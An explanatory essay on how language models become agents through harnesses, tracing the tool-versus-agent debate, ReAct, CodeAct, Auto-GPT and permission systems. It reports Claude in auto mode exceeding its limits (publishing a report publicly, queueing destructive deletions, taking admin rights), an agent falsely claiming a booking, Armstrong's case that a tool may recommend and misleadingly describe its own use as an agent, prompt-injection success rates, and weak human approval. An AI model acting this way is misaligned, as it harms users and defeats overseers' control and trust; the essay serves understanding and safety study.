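# How a Language Model That Is Not an Agent Can Be Made into One: Running Its Outputs, Self-Calls and the Line Between Tool and Agent

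## Language models, tools and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a continuation of it, the completion. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on LLMs. By itself, an LLM can only produce text, so it cannot open a web page, run a command or spend money, and it stops when it has finished a completion. But a completion can be a line of computer code or an instruction such as "buy a ticket for the 7:04". A small amount of extra software can run the code or buy the ticket, paste the result into a new prompt and call the model again. Programmers now do this routinely, and most people in the field call the combined system an agent.

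Turning a language model into an agent matters to AI safety because of an old hope that a machine which only answers questions would be much less dangerous than one which acts. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered a hypothetical superintelligence and concluded that restricting it to answering questions might make it safer but would still leave it potentially dangerous. Language models have since made the question practical, because programs that only answer now exist and anyone who can write a short script can turn one into an agent.

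### From prompt to completion

Before the model runs, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its integer index in a fixed vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called weights, stay fixed during use. It takes the whole list of integers and returns the estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the list, and the model runs again on the longer list. This repeats until the routine draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

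Take the prompt "The cheapest train from Paris to Lyon is usually the". The model might give 30% to "early", 15% to "slow" and small change to tens of thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). If the draw gives "early", the next run starts from "usually the early". For a prompt x and a completion made of tokens y₁ to yₘ, the chance of getting exactly that completion is a product with one factor per run:

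P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

"Next-token prediction" means this and no more. The phrase leaves open what the function computes on the way to its probabilities, and people who conclude from it that a model cannot look ahead are concluding too much. (To put a high probability on the right first line of a proof, it helps to have worked out something about the rest.)

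The context window limits how much text a single call to the model can handle. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the model was trained on. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500. However, accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows.

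A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation because the program around it sends the whole conversation again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states that the service is stateless, so developers always send the full history. Developers can also write the replies attributed to Claude in that history, and the model has no record to check them against. Anthropic has begun to offer short-lived storage of conversations on its servers, where a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Even then, everything that persists between calls is stored outside the model, by a program that also controls what is kept.

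### What training rewards

The weights come from training, and the stages of training differ in what they score.

In pretraining, developers collect an enormous body of text and adjust the model's weights to put more probability on the token that came next, which means reducing the average of −log P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) over the collection. The text is fixed in advance, so the model's outputs can't change the correct next token. After this stage alone, a model continues a prompt rather than answering it. Given "Find the cheapest train to Lyon", it may well return "Find a hotel near the station", because the collection contains many lists of chores.

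Later training turns a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers, including examples of instructions and how to follow them. They then adjust it towards answers that people find acceptable, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning means, roughly, letting the model produce outputs, scoring them, and changing the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

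The newest large stage of training keeps the scoring but replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025* traces this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek estimated that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of the model it started from, which is cheap by the standards of the field. In a year-end review that Willison (2025) quotes, the researcher Andrej Karpathy called the method the "de facto new major stage" of 2025 and reported that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps.

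A model can also be trained on long tasks that involve many actions. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, developers run a model through whole tasks with tools, score the runs and update the weights from the scores. Sometimes they score a run only once, at the end. The model's weights then depend on whether it completed its tasks, as well as on whether it predicted the next word in its training text.

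Much of the worry about goals comes from that difference. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, and that reward training makes matters worse because it favours outputs for their effects on whoever or whatever scores them. They propose, but do not demonstrate, that this is the root cause of misaligned behaviour.

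### Predictors, tools, oracles and agents

A predictor takes a query and returns a forecast or a continuation of text, and does nothing else. A bare pretrained model is one example. Another is the system that Bengio and colleagues propose at LawZero, a nonprofit research group, which would take a statement and a context and return the probability that the statement is true. They distinguish predicting what agents will do from being an agent that skews its predictions to bring about some outcome. A predictor in their sense could forecast a swindler's next lie without having any interest in whether the swindle succeeds.

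The term tool AI owes much to Karnofsky's (2012) *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that hoped to give a future superintelligence the right goals. Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. On this account, an agent and a tool can both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, along with the likely consequences of A and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose which kind of system to have, and Karnofsky thought they could separate the two in nearly all existing software.

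The summary matters more than it seems to, because a program that prints only "take the A6" leaves the action to a person but gives them very little information to base a decision on.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That sounds like a tool, but the disagreement is over whether the system producing the answers has aims of its own. Karnofsky complained that the oracle literature assumed either a confined AI with its own aims or one built so carefully that it wanted to be helpful, whereas a tool would want nothing. This difference matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust an answer, because an oracle with aims might choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

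As a working definition, an agent is a system that chooses actions towards a goal, observes the results and adjusts. Others use looser or stricter definitions, and some researchers have proposed formal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight" as agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model directs the process and picks the tools, and uses "workflow" for those in which the programmer's code fixes the path. A script that always asks a model to pick a fare and then buys it would be a workflow by that standard, even though it spends money.

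A harness is the ordinary program around a model that sends prompts, runs outputs and returns results. "Scaffold" and "wrapper" usually mean the same thing. Hugging Face prefers "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs, but notes that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code use "harness" for everything except the model. An agent loop is a harness that repeatedly asks the model for an action, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt. Practitioners shorten this to "agent = model + harness".

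### The cheapest train to Lyon

Suppose a traveller in Paris types "find the cheapest train to Lyon" into a chat window with no tools behind it. An instruction-trained model might reply with a sentence or two recommending low-cost services and an early midweek departure. This advice is based on patterns in old text and includes no current fares. Any mistake in it has no effect until somebody relies on it.

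Suppose the traveller relies on the model, finds on the railway's website that the cheap 7:04 has sold out, and types this into the chat. The model suggests looking at mid-morning trains, and the traveller buys a seat on the 9:30. Together, the traveller and the model fit the definition of an agent rather well, because they have a goal, act, observe and change their plan. But the traveller supplied everything except the suggestions, and could also have rejected the 9:30 after noticing that it leaves from a station an hour outside the city.

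To make a loop that books train tickets by itself, someone has to write a harness with two tools, one that searches fares and one that buys tickets. Bolin's account of Codex describes the pattern. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the traveller's request. The model returns a completion in a fixed format that names the search tool and a date. The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it and appends the list of fares to the prompt. On the next call, the completion names the buying tool and the 7:04 train at €19. The harness sends the order, the railway's server reports that the train is full, and the harness appends that to the prompt too. On the third call, the completion names the 9:30 at €25, and the purchase goes through. The harness appends the confirmation and calls the model again. This time the model returns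 a message to the traveller with no tool request, so the harness stops.

That took four calls to a model that keeps nothing between them, so each prompt had to include what had happened so far and was longer than the last. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the software replaces it with a condensed version for later calls to use. Many harnesses also cap the number of rounds in case the model never produces the stopping message.

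The completion that named the 7:04 would have been advice in the chat window, but in the loop it was an attempt to spend €19. The weights could be identical in both cases, since the difference lies in what received the text. The loop also makes it possible for the model to report an action that didn't happen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", and points out that the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

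A harness can pause and ask the traveller before every purchase, so that a person makes that decision while the rest of the loop stays the same. Codex has similar settings for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. It also runs its own shell tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. The sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from outside, so those must enforce their own limits.

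### What "non-agentic" still describes

In 2026, the leading developers train their models to work in loops like this one and sell them as agents. Anthropic offers a ready-made harness as well as direct access to its models. Hugging Face observes that products such as Codex and Claude Code pair a particular model with a particular harness, and that the two are "designed and optimized together". The claim that language models only predict text no longer describes the main commercial systems.

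The term "non-agentic LLM" still applies to bare pretrained models. It also describes a way of using any model, in which someone asks a question and reads the answer. This use is common, and Anthropic advises developers that a well-prepared single call is enough for many applications. But a model used this way may have been trained extensively on rewarded tasks. The term also fits certain proposed designs, of which LawZero's is the most developed on paper. The proposal sets requirements for the step that prepares the training data but leaves the algorithm for later.

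An earlier paper on the LawZero design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), names three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the available ways to act. A model confined to a chat window without tools lacks most affordances but keeps any goal-directedness it acquired in training. LawZero's design aims to leave out the goals as well. Even so, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument does not rule out someone building the finished predictor into an agent.

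It therefore matters how much of the booking came from the loop, the tools and the growing prompt, and how much was already in the completions. The traveller typed in the goal of a cheap ticket, so another question is where a goal would come from if nobody typed one in. And if one permission setting can move a system from agent towards tool, the line between the two is not obvious.

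## A loop that acts on a predictor's answers

In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky wondered why a very capable AI would need to act at all. If a computer could work out what the world would look like after each possible action, its builders could have it only report the results. Karnofsky discussed this by phone and then over six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and who took the Singularity Institute's warnings seriously. Their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) includes pseudocode for the reporting machine and a short argument that almost anyone could turn it into a program that acts.

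### The master program

Karnofsky's first sketch was two lines long. One line computed a prediction from the available data and a hypothetical action, and the other printed it. A fuller version followed a few days later, with Google Maps as the model. In tidied notation it runs:

```
U = goal_from(user_request)
best = nothing
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
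    if U(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

The data and the list of actions stay fixed while the program runs. The last line opens something like a route map, which breaks the chosen action into parts and shows the predicted results at different times and under different conditions. Karnofsky pointed out that only `predict` had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked which function Tallinn found worrying, Tallinn named `predict`.

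Tallinn had already described three scenarios. In one, the machine can't predict the effects of changing its own code, so it is no more capable than its makers and nothing dramatic happens. In another, it can predict them and makes the changes, becoming more capable each round. In the third, it could improve itself but doesn't, either because of a safeguard or because it has no drive to. Karnofsky's reporting program fits this third scenario, and Tallinn thought it unstable. Someone could, deliberately or through a bug, connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master program might query the predictor for improvements to the predictor's code and install them. Or it might leave the code alone and repeatedly query the predictor for packets of data to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere, sending each answer as it arrived.

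Nothing inside the predictor concerns oxygen in that example. The goal sits in the few lines that choose the question and send the packets.

Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, but worried more about an owner who asked it how to take over the world and then followed the instructions. When Tallinn asked directly whether adding a main loop was trivial, the answer was "Probably though not definitely". A program that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. (Packets can hire able-bodied humans, so this doubt is weaker than it looks.)

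Karnofsky also argued that people let software act only once they are very confident that it is safe. Connecting Google Maps to a car so that it could drive, for example, would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn expected rival groups to cut the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky accepted that this competitive pressure existed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner of such a machine would probably win anyway. The writer Gwern Branwen later built a full economic argument on that pressure.

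Tallinn also suspected that `predict` might do harm by itself, for example by seizing extra computers to answer a hard question. By June Tallinn was describing the function as "a rug" with every unsolved problem underneath it. Karnofsky saw it as a plain calculation, since anything that compares actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them, and people do this all the time. That dispute is hard to settle in the abstract, but the master program doesn't depend on it, because the loop would work as well with a harmless predictor as with a harmful one, provided that the forecasts were good.

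### Karnofsky's case for tools, and Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky made the case publicly in the 2012 essay that defined tool AI. A reader reposted the relevant part for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It contains the definitions and Karnofsky's answers to three replies he kept hearing.

One objection was that powerful AI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky answered that a tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds and then stop, producing a better tool. Another objection was that a good forecaster must collect data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would work from the data it had and report when more would help and why. People could then stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that those steps worked as intended. A third objection was that somebody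 would build an agent anyway to win a race for power. Karnofsky replied that such a person would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless people. With this reply, Karnofsky more or less conceded that the loop is easy to write.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He counted four "magical" components in the pseudocode, parts whose workings nobody had specified: one that infers what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without trying them all, and one that explains the chosen plan. A safe tool would need all four to work, so building one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

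The explaining part got the most attention. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer, no human can check how the resulting protein will fold. A designer might then let the program choose whichever report leaves the user best informed, or best off, but then the report becomes an action that the program selects for its effects. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, and the patient gives up and dies, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

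Karnofsky's pseudocode doesn't select reports that way. In the comments below the reply, Karnofsky insisted that the printing routine would be fixed and have no goal, and that Google Maps already makes unreadable calculations useful through a good display. Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison would hold for a superhuman plan, and pointed to the algorithm that won Netflix's million-dollar prize for film recommendations. It blended 107 other algorithms, which made it very hard to tell why it suggested a particular film. The main disagreement is whether a fixed routine can make a superhuman plan understandable. Language models have changed that dispute because they can write fluent explanations of anything, though a fluent explanation may not match the computation behind the answer.

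Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for a human. A computer reallocates its memory without a person's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that requires their input and overlook the rest.

Karnofsky later moved some way towards the other side. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) announced the change, and a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent easier and quicker to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made programs much harder to inspect than Karnofsky had assumed. AI researchers also had not taken up the tool argument. Karnofsky still thought the approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

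### One line of difference

The loop argument is easier to test when written out. Let h be the history, meaning everything that the program has done and observed so far. The predictor supplies P(o | a, h), the probability of outcome o if action a follows history h. A utility function U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the program's author prefers. The expected utility of an action is then

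EU(a | h) = Σₒ P(o | a, h) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The program picks the action with the highest EU. Both the tool and the agent fit in the same few lines:

```
repeat:
    a = the action with the highest EU(a | h)
    o = print_and_wait(a)    # tool: a person decides, acts and types in the result
    o = execute(a)           # agent: the program acts and reads the result
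    h = h + (a, o)
```

With only the `print_and_wait` line, the program is Karnofsky's tool in repeated use, and with only the `execute` line, it is Tallinn's master program. Both versions use the same predictor and utility function.

We return to the traveller from Paris, who has three morning trains to Lyon to choose from. Using invented numbers, we say a booked seat is worth 100 minus the fare in euros and a refused order is worth zero.

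| Train and fare | Value of a seat | Chance of a seat at first | EU at first | Chance after the refusal | EU after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04, €19 | 81 | 0.90 | 72.9 | 0.02 | 1.6 |
| 8:04, €21 | 79 | 0.90 | 71.1 | 0.60 | 47.4 |
| 9:30, €25 | 75 | 0.92 | 69.0 | 0.88 | 66.0 |

At first the 7:04 scores highest. The tool prints "7:04" and waits, while the agent orders the ticket and the railway's server replies that the train is full. That reply goes into the history, and the predictor's forecasts change because a full 7:04 is a sign that commuters are filling the 8:04 too, though the 9:30 is hardly affected. On the second pass the agent orders a ticket for the 9:30.

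A traveller who had printed the first ranking and worked down it would have tried the 8:04 next. The program made a better second choice because it used the refusal, which was information that neither the predictor nor U contained. A person using the tool could get the same benefit by typing in the refusal, but the agent version does not need a person present. The assembled program meets the working definition of an agent, even though the predictor is still only answering questions.

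### What the loop needs from its predictor

With three trains, the program can score every option, but most real problems have far more options. The loop above looks only one step ahead. If it had to compare whole plans of twenty steps with three choices at each, there would be about 3.5 billion plans. In Tallinn's oxygen example, a single 1,500-byte packet can have more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ different contents, so no computer will ever be able to run Karnofsky's `for each action` line over all of them.

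Yudkowsky's most technical objection was that a real planner can't check every possible action. A route planner, for example, could use a search method such as A*, which estimates the remaining distance to the destination and explores the promising routes first. For a Rubik's Cube, nobody has a perfect measure of the distance between two positions, and researchers took about thirty years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A general planner would therefore return a good answer that its search found easy to reach, and the quirks of the search would shape that answer along with U. The formal argument is therefore an idealisation, but a loop that finds only decent actions will still push towards its goal, though less efficiently and less predictably.

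The forecasts also have to be accurate for actions that nobody has taken. Suppose that in the railway's records, people who order a seat nine minutes before departure nearly always get one. Many of them had seen on the station board that there was room. A program that orders without checking the board will get a seat less often than the records suggest, because the records cover only people who chose to order. A commenter on the repost of Karnofsky's objection raised a subtler version of this problem, asking whether `predict` should forecast what happens if humans carry out the action, or only what happens if the program prints it.

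Picking the action with the highest score makes the predictor's errors worse. Suppose the true value of every action is 70, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. With three actions, the highest score will average about 74. With a thousand, it will average about 86, and the program will pick the action that the predictor overrates most. A wider search therefore finds more good actions, but also more actions that only look good because of the predictor's errors. Feedback corrects mistakes that can be undone, but it comes too late for those that can't, such as emptying a bank account.

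Errors can also build up from one step to the next. If each step succeeds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a twenty-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This calculation leaves out feedback, though people often use it to argue that long-running agents can't work. If the program notices each failure and retries the step once, each step's chance of success rises to 0.9975, and the chance of finishing all twenty rises to about 95%. So a lot depends on whether the program can detect failures. A refused order is easy to detect, but a ticket for the wrong Tuesday looks like a success until the day of travel.

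### Language models in the loop

Language-model agents avoid the enumeration problem by never listing the possible actions. The model predicts what comes next in a record of someone carrying out the task, and the program doesn't have to compute expected utilities. The goal is usually a sentence in the prompt.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early version of this pattern. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google language model, with a few worked examples, without changing its weights. Each example alternated between a thought, an action and an observation. They described the model as a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each next action given the context so far, and expanded the set of actions to include any piece of language. Writing a thought changes nothing outside the program and returns no observation, but the thought stays in the context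 and so influences later steps.

For questions of fact, the harness let the model take three actions: search Wikipedia for a page and get its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues tested the model on HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, and Fever, which consists of claims to check. They compared the same model with and without a harness by removing the thoughts, the actions or both from the examples.

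| Prompt | Thoughts | Actions | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | yes | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act | no | yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Access to Wikipedia raised the Fever scores by about two to five points and lowered the HotpotQA scores by two or three. The benefit was modest, although the search tool was deliberately weak. The kinds of mistake changed more than the scores did. The researchers read 200 transcripts and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with thoughts alone and none of the failures with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Useless search results caused another 23%. The best scores, 35.1% on HotpotQA and 64.6%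 on Fever, came from systems that started with one method and switched to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

Other tests required the model to act. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a piece of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. ReAct with its best prompt completed 71% of the games, compared with 45% for actions without thoughts and 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert examples per type of task. In WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million products, ReAct met all of the buyer's requirements in 40% of cases, while human experts did so in about 60%. Neither test has a score for the bare model, because it can't take actions without a harness.

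*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for those gains. Based on its experiments, it attributes performance in ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task, not to mixing thoughts with actions or to the content of the thoughts. Even swapping in synonyms lowered performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of how models plan, but a weaker objection to the loop argument, because the model still acted through the harness, whatever the reason for its success.

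ReAct's actions came from a short list, and later harnesses replaced the list with a programming language. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, called their version CodeAct. The model writes Python, the harness runs it, and the output or error message becomes the next observation. To compare fares on thirty dates, an agent choosing actions from a list needs thirty rounds of request and reply. In Python, it can write one loop that checks every date, stores the fares in a variable and picks the lowest. It can also use any published Python package, so developers don't have to build each tool by hand.

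The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, with a limit of ten rounds. With the same weights, GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) solved 74.4% of the tasks when it acted in Python, 53.7% when it wrote its actions as formatted text and 52.4% when it wrote them in JSON, a standard data format. Code gave the best success rate for 12 of the 17 models, though some did better with JSON, and the weaker open models solved almost nothing in any format. So a harness can bring out a lot of ability or very little, depending on the model. Code also lets a single action contain practically anything, including further calls to the model, which is how recursive language models work.

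### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Auto-GPT introduced the loop to the public in the spring of 2023. According to Fortune (2023), a developer named Richards uploaded the program on 30 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a library for linking prompts, and to Pinecone, a database that served as a memory for earlier responses. Significant Gravitas promised on the *Auto-GPT* page that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

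Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI at about the same time. He told Fast Company Middle East that the design copied his personal routine: do the first thing on the list, add new tasks during the day, and reorder the list at night. BabyAGI used calls to GPT-4 to complete a task, add new ones and reorder the list, then started again. Both programs closely resembled Tallinn's master program, except that the user typed in the goal as a sentence and nobody had to define a measurable quantity such as the oxygen level.

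They didn't work very well. Tom's Hardware tested both programs and could not find "a single practical use case" that either handled properly. It observed that GPT-4's ordinary mistakes grew because the agent kept going down the wrong path. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* reported that Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops for long periods without producing a result, and that many developers thought it unfit for production.

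The premises above partly explain this. Tasks such as "research the market" don't return an error message when they go wrong, so the loop had few chances to correct itself. A self-extending task list never empties if each finished task adds more than one new task on average. The models also had little practice. Yao and colleagues had already found that when they only prompted smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of their four methods on HotpotQA. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful transcripts, ReAct became the best, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat a model almost eight times its size prompted with any of the four methods. The companies that later made agents work trained their models on tasks of this kind and wrote better harnesses.

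### What the executor supplies

The executor is the part of the harness that runs the model's output instead of printing it. It is often a small piece of code, but it accounts for most of the difference between an agent and a chat window.

The loop gives the completions their side effects. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept these close to zero, since their model could not edit Wikipedia and the store sold nothing real. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases with fewer limits, all stopped by an automated check. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it set out to kill processes across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, it was asked to set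 up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control.

The executor also stores information the model can't keep between calls, using Python variables, files or a database like Auto-GPT's. Both tasks and mistakes can therefore persist beyond a single context window.

Observations also reach the model through the executor, so whoever writes the text that comes back can influence the next action. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page for an agent to read. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, ran 72 such attacks ten times each in July 2026. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the harness gave the model full access and 5.83% when the harness automatically reviewed its actions. Against Anthropic's newest models, they succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with the checks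 off and never with them on. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI updated its review mode soon afterwards, so I'd treat the ranking of the companies with some caution. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two results is more useful, because only the harness settings changed. A model with no executor would have scored zero because it can't carry out the hidden instructions.

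### Who approves the actions

Permissions determine which completions run, and Karnofsky's human would make that decision. Many coding agents ask the user before running a risky command. How much protection this gives depends on how the user responds.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, by Anthropic's figures. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. But by June 2026, about half of those who use Claude Code from the command line had also written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of those rules covered any Python program, which in practice means almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks turned off. Karnofsky had predicted that people would hold back until they were very confident, and perhaps these users are. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in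 Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports a more favourable pattern from an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted more often when something looked wrong.

Anthropic then tested how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Real users may refuse more often, because they are working on their own projects and have more to lose. Even so, if people catch only about one dangerous command in seven, their approval is a weak safeguard.

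An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Since August 2026, Anthropic has used that classifier by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, in place of most requests to the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Karnofsky's 2012 essay proposed something similar, dropping steps of human review that had proved reliable, but Anthropic dropped this step partly because people were performing it badly. The company still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

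The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan gives users something to disagree with, and it is close to the summary of actions and consequences that Karnofsky wanted a tool to provide.

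## When the model's answer is itself an agent

In Tallinn's "master program", a person or a bug supplied the loop. A capable planner could also supply it by returning a plan to run the planner as an agent. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, argued in a short post, *Tools want to become agents*, that this would be the best plan for many goals.

### The planner as one of its user's resources

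Suppose a user asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal. A realistic plan has to stay within the user's energy, money and influence, and the best plans make the most of these resources. The AI is also one of the user's resources. If it is very capable, it may be worth more than all the others combined, so the most effective plan is to let it pursue the goal as an agent. Armstrong expected this to hold for almost any goal, and to hold more strongly the smarter the AI is.

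The train bookings show the effect on a small scale. Using the same invented numbers, suppose the traveller can place at most two orders. Working down the printed ranking, trying the 7:04 and then the 8:04, has an expected value of 72.9 + 0.1 × 47.4, or about 77.6. Another plan is to let the program order the 7:04 and, if that order is refused, take account of the refusal and order the 9:30. This plan's expected value is 72.9 + 0.1 × 66.0 = 79.5. A tool that ranked whole plans instead of trains would therefore put "let this program buy the ticket" first, by just under two points, even without any preference for being used.

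The traveller could get the same 79.5 by typing in the refusal and following the new recommendation. Armstrong also allowed for this possibility, in which a plan makes the AI an agent indirectly by getting people to consult it often and always do what it recommends. Alternatively, the plan might copy the AI's software into an agent, or have that result as a side effect of something complicated.

The printed list would win if the traveller would give up three points to keep a program away from the bank account and the score included that preference. The tool must also be able to propose its own use as an agent. Karnofsky's tool chose from a fixed list of actions, and if that list contains only trains, "use me as an agent" can never rank first. Armstrong's argument applies to a planner that can return any kind of plan, including plans that use the planner itself, and that scores plans only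 by how well they achieve the stated goal.

One commenter thought the user could prevent this by telling the tool to do a finite task and stop, because an agent created for the task would carry on, so creating one would disobey the instruction. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit the plan. The tool can print its suggestion and halt as instructed, and the suggestion can still be to run the tool as an agent. Telling the tool to stop its current algorithm also doesn't tell it to keep later effects small.

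The commenter still objected, arguing that an agent is only useful for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, so people could avoid the problem by not setting such goals. The reply was that anyone who could write a goal with reliable limits would have solved most of the problem of making AI safe. The commenter claimed to write such a goal every time they used Google Maps.

Both sides have a point, because they had different systems in mind. Google's programmers limited the search to routes before any user typed a destination. Another commenter observed that narrowing the search safely is the hard part, and nobody has done it for a system that can return any text.

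Armstrong also thought that a tool might hide this part of its plan. Another commenter doubted it, expecting a single-minded machine to answer plainly, "remove my restrictions and tell me to cure cancer". In Armstrong's counterexample, two plans both make the AI an agent and give it resources, but one is described accurately and the other is described as "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If the tool scores plans by their chance of success once people start on them, the accurately described plan scores lower, because somebody will read it and object. The tool then recommends the misleading plan without intending to deceive anyone. Karnofsky's fixed printing routine would prevent this, since it would generate the description from the plan instead of letting the tool choose one.

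### A model with every reason to be safe

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, put a language model in the tool's place. The essay is a story addressed to "you", the builder of a model like GPT with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. The builder has read the arguments about AI safety and believes that the model's limits answer them:

- It has no wants. It answers as well as it can because training made it do so, and training never rewarded gathering resources in order to answer better later.
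- It doesn't plan. It has no memory between runs, and one pass through the network is worth perhaps ten seconds of human thought. Most of its training consisted of predicting existing text, where a plan spanning several outputs would have been useless.
- It is not an unfathomable superintelligence. People can check its ideas, and nothing it works out accumulates from one run to the next.
- It is not grounded in reality. It learned from fact and fiction alike and has no conception of itself as a particular system on particular hardware.
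- Its knowledge has gaps. It doesn't know the date, where it is running or who is using it, so a ten-second plan for a disaster would get the details wrong.
- It isn't robust. Its abilities are a heap of special-purpose tricks and memorised material, with no general reasoning procedure that could run for as long as someone liked.

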